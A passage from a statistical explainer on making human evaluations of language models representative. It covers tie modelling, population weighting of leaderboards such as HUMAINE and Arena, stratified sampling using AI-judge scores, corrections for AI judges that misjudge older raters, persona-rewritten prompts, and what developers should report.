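The constant ν sets how common ties are. Two equally good models tie in a fraction ν/(2 + ν) of comparisons, so a ν of 0.22 gives 10% ties, about the rate Petrova and colleagues found for the overall winner. For trust and safety, 65% of comparisons were ties, which would require a ν of about 3.7. If ν is 0.22 and η is 0.2, model i wins 54% of the time, ties 10% and loses 36%.

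The analysis estimates the group adjustments with a multilevel model, as in MRP, and then weights them by each group's share w of the population:

θᵢ(population) = θᵢ + (1/√3) · [Σ w · uᵢ(age) + Σ w · uᵢ(ethnicity) + Σ w · uᵢ(politics)]

where each sum runs over the groups for that attribute. A model's final score is the number of points it would expect from playing each of the other 27 models once, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. The average score is 13.5.

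The adjustments for each attribute add up to zero, so the baseline skill already counts every age group equally, and weighting by age has little effect. Suppose a model's adjustments are +0.3 for people aged 18 to 34 (29% of adults), zero for the middle group (32%) and −0.3 for people 55 and over (39%). Weighting lowers the model's skill by only 0.03. Weighting by ethnicity could matter more, because the baseline gives each of the four American ethnic groups a quarter of the influence, although most adults are White. Petrova and colleagues report neither an unweighted ranking nor an effective sample size, so it is unclear how much the weights changed the results.

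Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 96% probability of being the best model, but many of the lower-ranked models were too close to rank reliably. Models' ranks differed more between age groups (2.8 places on average) than between ethnic groups (1.3) or political groups (1.5). The strata had similar numbers of comparisons, so chance should have moved ranks about as much for ethnicity as for age. Most of the extra movement by age therefore probably isn't due to chance.

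Why the age groups disagreed is less clear. Participants chose their own topics, so older people may have ranked a model lower because they disliked its style or because they asked about subjects it handled badly. Having people of different ages judge the same conversations would distinguish these explanations.

### The limits of HUMAINE

HUMAINE's participants came from an opt-in panel with very few older non-users, so developers can learn very little about that group from the study. Its three authors work for Prolific, which supplies participants for a fee and benefits if developers decide they need representative samples. They have published the data, so other researchers can check the results.

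The strata and weights leave out gender and education. Omitting education is more worrying, since the same omission was one of the faults in the Facebook vaccination survey. Neither country's census records political affiliation, so the weights for politics must rely on another source, whose errors would carry over into the ranking.

The analysis also adds up the effects of age, ethnicity and politics without allowing for interactions. If older Democrats liked a model but older Republicans and younger Democrats didn't, the analysis would miss the pattern. Petrova and colleagues checked this assumption by comparing how often different groups declared ties. Interactions explained between 7% and 50% of the variation, depending on the country and the pair of attributes. The largest deviation was 2.0 percentage points in the United States and 8.5 in Britain, where one combination had only 26 observations.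 These deviations are mostly small, but two groups can declare ties equally often and still prefer different models.

### When two models change places

An operator who knows the voters' ages can weight a leaderboard by multiplying each vote's term in the Bradley-Terry loss by the voter's weight. With only two models, this gives the same result as a weighted average. For example, if 10,000 randomly chosen American chatbot users each write a prompt and compare models X and Y, the estimated probability that X beats Y is X's weighted share of the votes.

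| Age | Share of voters | Share of adults | Prefer X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 27.2% | 20.2% | 62% |
| 30–49 | 42.0% | 33.6% | 55% |
| 50–64 | 20.0% | 23.3% | 44% |
| 65 and over | 10.8% | 22.9% | 30% |

Weighting lowers the share who prefer X from 52.0% to 48.1%, which puts Y in first place. On Arena's scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, X goes from 14 points ahead to 13 points behind. Both gaps are smaller than the 17 points between the two identical copies that Singh and colleagues submitted, so sampling error matters as much as weighting.

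With 10,000 votes, the margin of error is about one percentage point, and both leads are clear. With 1,000 votes, it is about three points, and neither ranking would be reliable. An operator who sees two models change places should check the margins before announcing a new leader.

### Making human judgments go further

Representative judges are expensive, so developers often use AI judges, language models that grade responses in place of people. Even an inaccurate AI judge can help if the developer uses its scores to choose which responses people will grade. The developer sorts all the responses into bins by AI score, draws a random sample from each bin for people to judge, and calculates

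estimate = Σ (N_h / N) · ȳ_h

where N_h is the number of responses in bin h, N is the total number and ȳ_h is the average human judgment in the bin's sample. The AI scores don't enter the average, so their errors can't bias it.

Suppose people approve of 90% of the responses in the higher-scoring half and 30% of those in the lower-scoring half. The overall approval rate is 60%, and a judgment of a randomly drawn response has a variance of 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. Within the two halves, the variances are 0.09 and 0.21, which average 0.15. Drawing 50 responses from each half therefore gives as precise an estimate as drawing 160 at random from the whole set.

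*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou et al., 2026) tested grouping responses into bins by AI score, using datasets where people had already judged every response, so the right answer was known. On three datasets of human preferences, using ten bins lowered the mean squared error by 7% to 38% for the same number of human judgments. A developer can also use the AI scores to correct the estimate, for example by lowering it if the sampled responses had unusually high scores. But once the responses were in ten bins, the best linear correction reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%.

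Giving more human judgments to the bins where the AI judge seems unsure is riskier. Across 19 question-answering systems, its effect on error ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase. In the worst case, the AI judge was almost certain that the answers in the top bin were good, so that bin received five human judgments instead of 25. People approved only 77% of those answers. Liu and colleagues recommend sampling each bin in proportion to its size as a starting point. With very few judgments, using fewer bins may also work better, since two judgments give little information about a bin.

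These bins balance only the responses, so a developer still needs judges from every stratum and population weights for their answers. The bins also help least with groups whose opinions the AI judge predicts badly. If older people approve of 65% of the responses in the higher-scoring half and 55% in the lower-scoring half, the variance falls by only 1%. The method would then make results much more precise for younger people but barely more precise for older people.

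### Sending raters where AI judges do worst

*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) proposes perspective-driven inference, a method that collects more human judgments from the groups that an AI judge predicts badly. First, the AI judges every item and human raters judge a random sample. A second model then learns to predict the size of the AI judge's error from the rater's age, gender and other attributes. The developer collects the remaining human judgments in batches, choosing raters more often from groups with larger predicted errors.

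This deliberately unbalances the data, so the estimate needs a correction. In its simplest form, the estimate for group g is

(1/N_g) · Σ [ aᵢ + (cᵢ/πᵢ) · (yᵢ − aᵢ) ]

where N_g is the number of possible judgments by members of the group, aᵢ is the AI judgment, yᵢ is the human one, πᵢ is the chance of collecting the human judgment, and cᵢ is 1 if the developer collected it and 0 if not. The average of cᵢ/πᵢ over repeated samples is 1, so the second part equals the AI judge's average error with its sign reversed. The estimate is therefore unbiased no matter how wrong the AI judge is, provided every πᵢ is above zero. Mehrotra and colleagues use a variant that also adjusts how much the estimate relies on the AI judgments.

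Suppose an AI judge predicts that older people would approve of 70% of 1,000 responses. Older raters then judge a random 100 of them and approve of 50%. The AI judge had predicted 72% for the same 100, which is 22 points too high. Subtracting this error from the original 70% gives a corrected estimate of 48%.

The correction is worth making. When Mehrotra and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate how offensive Reddit comments were, its estimates for people aged 50 and over were off by 25 to 28 percentage points, depending on the prompt. The error was largest when the prompt told it to answer as a person of that age. With 200 randomly chosen human judgments and a similar correction, the error was 5.6 points.

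Choosing raters by predicted error has weaker support. It lowered the error for people 50 and over only from 5.6 to 5.2 points, while the error for people aged 18 to 34 rose from 2.4 to 7.3. In a test with politeness ratings, it reduced the oldest group's error from 13.6 to 11.2 points, but the average error across age groups again rose. On two other datasets, about irony and hate speech, the AI judge's errors didn't differ clearly between groups, so the researchers expected no benefit and didn't test the method.

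The gains were small partly because the method barely changed who took part. In the politeness test, people 50 and over supplied 12 of the 200 human judgments, up from nine with random sampling. Dividing the judgments equally among the three age groups would have required about 67 from this group, more than the dataset contained. A developer who can recruit new raters should therefore set quotas first (see the section on recruitment) and use predicted errors only to decide how to spend the rest of the budget.

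Once the developer has an estimate for each group, it averages the estimates, weighting each by the group's share of the population. The developer can't leave this step to the AI judge, because a judge that is accurate for young users but 25 points off for older people would still look good on an evaluation set with few human judgments from older people.

### Rewriting prompts in other styles

Test questions tend to be neater and more formal than real requests. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) imitated a wider range of writing by describing 1,200 invented people to a language model and having it rewrite test questions as each of them would. The descriptions combined 100 basic characters with variations in age, education, gender or sexual identity, and native language. They instructed the model to keep all the information in each question and add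 none.

The researchers then had a language model check that each rewritten text still contained the information needed to answer the question. This check removed different questions for different personas. If one persona had lost more of the hard questions, its scores would have looked too high. To prevent this, the researchers grouped the questions by difficulty and used post-stratification to restore the original mix of difficulty.

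One study tested ten models on reading comprehension, common sense and programming. Qwen-3-32B's accuracy on common sense fell from 78% for the best quarter of the personas to 73% for the worst, and its accuracy on programming fell from 18% to 12%. Fourteen personas were in the worst quarter for at least six of the ten models on all three tests. Nine of them had less than a high school education, and four were elderly.

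The order of the ten models hardly changed, but the models differed widely in ability. When Truong and colleagues simulated a crowded programming leaderboard, a shift of five percentage points could move a model by as many as 16 places.

These results show that models are sensitive to writing style, but they don't establish how well models serve older or less educated people. Truong and colleagues warn that the personas show a language model's assumptions about how people write, not how real groups write. The rewritten questions also keep their original subjects, so some may be Python questions in the voice of an 80-year-old, which few 80-year-olds would ask.

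Rewritten prompts are useful for finding weaknesses but shouldn't get population weights. Giving rewritten "elderly" prompts 23% of the weight would make the evaluation look representative even though no older person had written any of them. A developer could check whether the rewriting is realistic by asking fifty older people to describe the same problems in their own words. If a model's score drops about as much on their versions as on the rewritten ones, the developer can be more confident in using rewriting for that kind of task.

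### What to report

A weighted score is hard to interpret without knowing how the developer produced it. A short table would be enough to compare X and Y.

| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Target population | All American adults |
| Judges | 10,000 randomly chosen chatbot users, one comparison each; no non-users |
| Prompts | Written by the judges |
| Weighting attributes | Age in four bands, using Census Bureau figures for July 2024 |
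| Unweighted result | 52.0% prefer X, ±1.0 |
| Weighted result | 48.1% prefer X, ±1.1 |
| Results by age, youngest first | 62%, 55%, 44%, 30% |
| Effective sample size | 8,500 overall; 1,080 for people 65 and over |

Listing the judges next to the target population shows the main weakness, which is that half of the target population is missing from the judges. The developer should report how much this could change the result. Here, X would lead instead if non-users preferred it about four percentage points more often than users of the same age did. That difference is small enough that the data don't settle which model American adults would prefer.

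The unweighted result shows what the voters preferred and how much the final figure depends on the weights. The results by age let someone with a different target population, such as a company whose customers are mostly retired, calculate their own average. They also show disagreements between age groups that the overall figure hides. In this example, the population looks almost evenly split, although 70% of the oldest group prefer Y.

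A ranking of many models needs a measure of uncertainty as well as scores. Liu and colleagues found that a method that estimates individual scores more accurately can still be worse at picking the best system, because a ranking depends on the differences between scores. A good way to express the uncertainty is to give the probability that each model is the best, as HUMAINE does.

Developers should also give the dates of the judgments and, if they publish absolute ratings, include a few unchanged models in every round. Without these models for comparison, a developer can't tell whether a model's ratings fell because it got worse or because people now expect more. Chen and colleagues used other models' results to estimate how much harsher Arena's voters had become each month. Subtracting this estimate from a model's own results cut the average upward trend in "both are bad" votes from 1.4 to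 0.2 percentage points a month.
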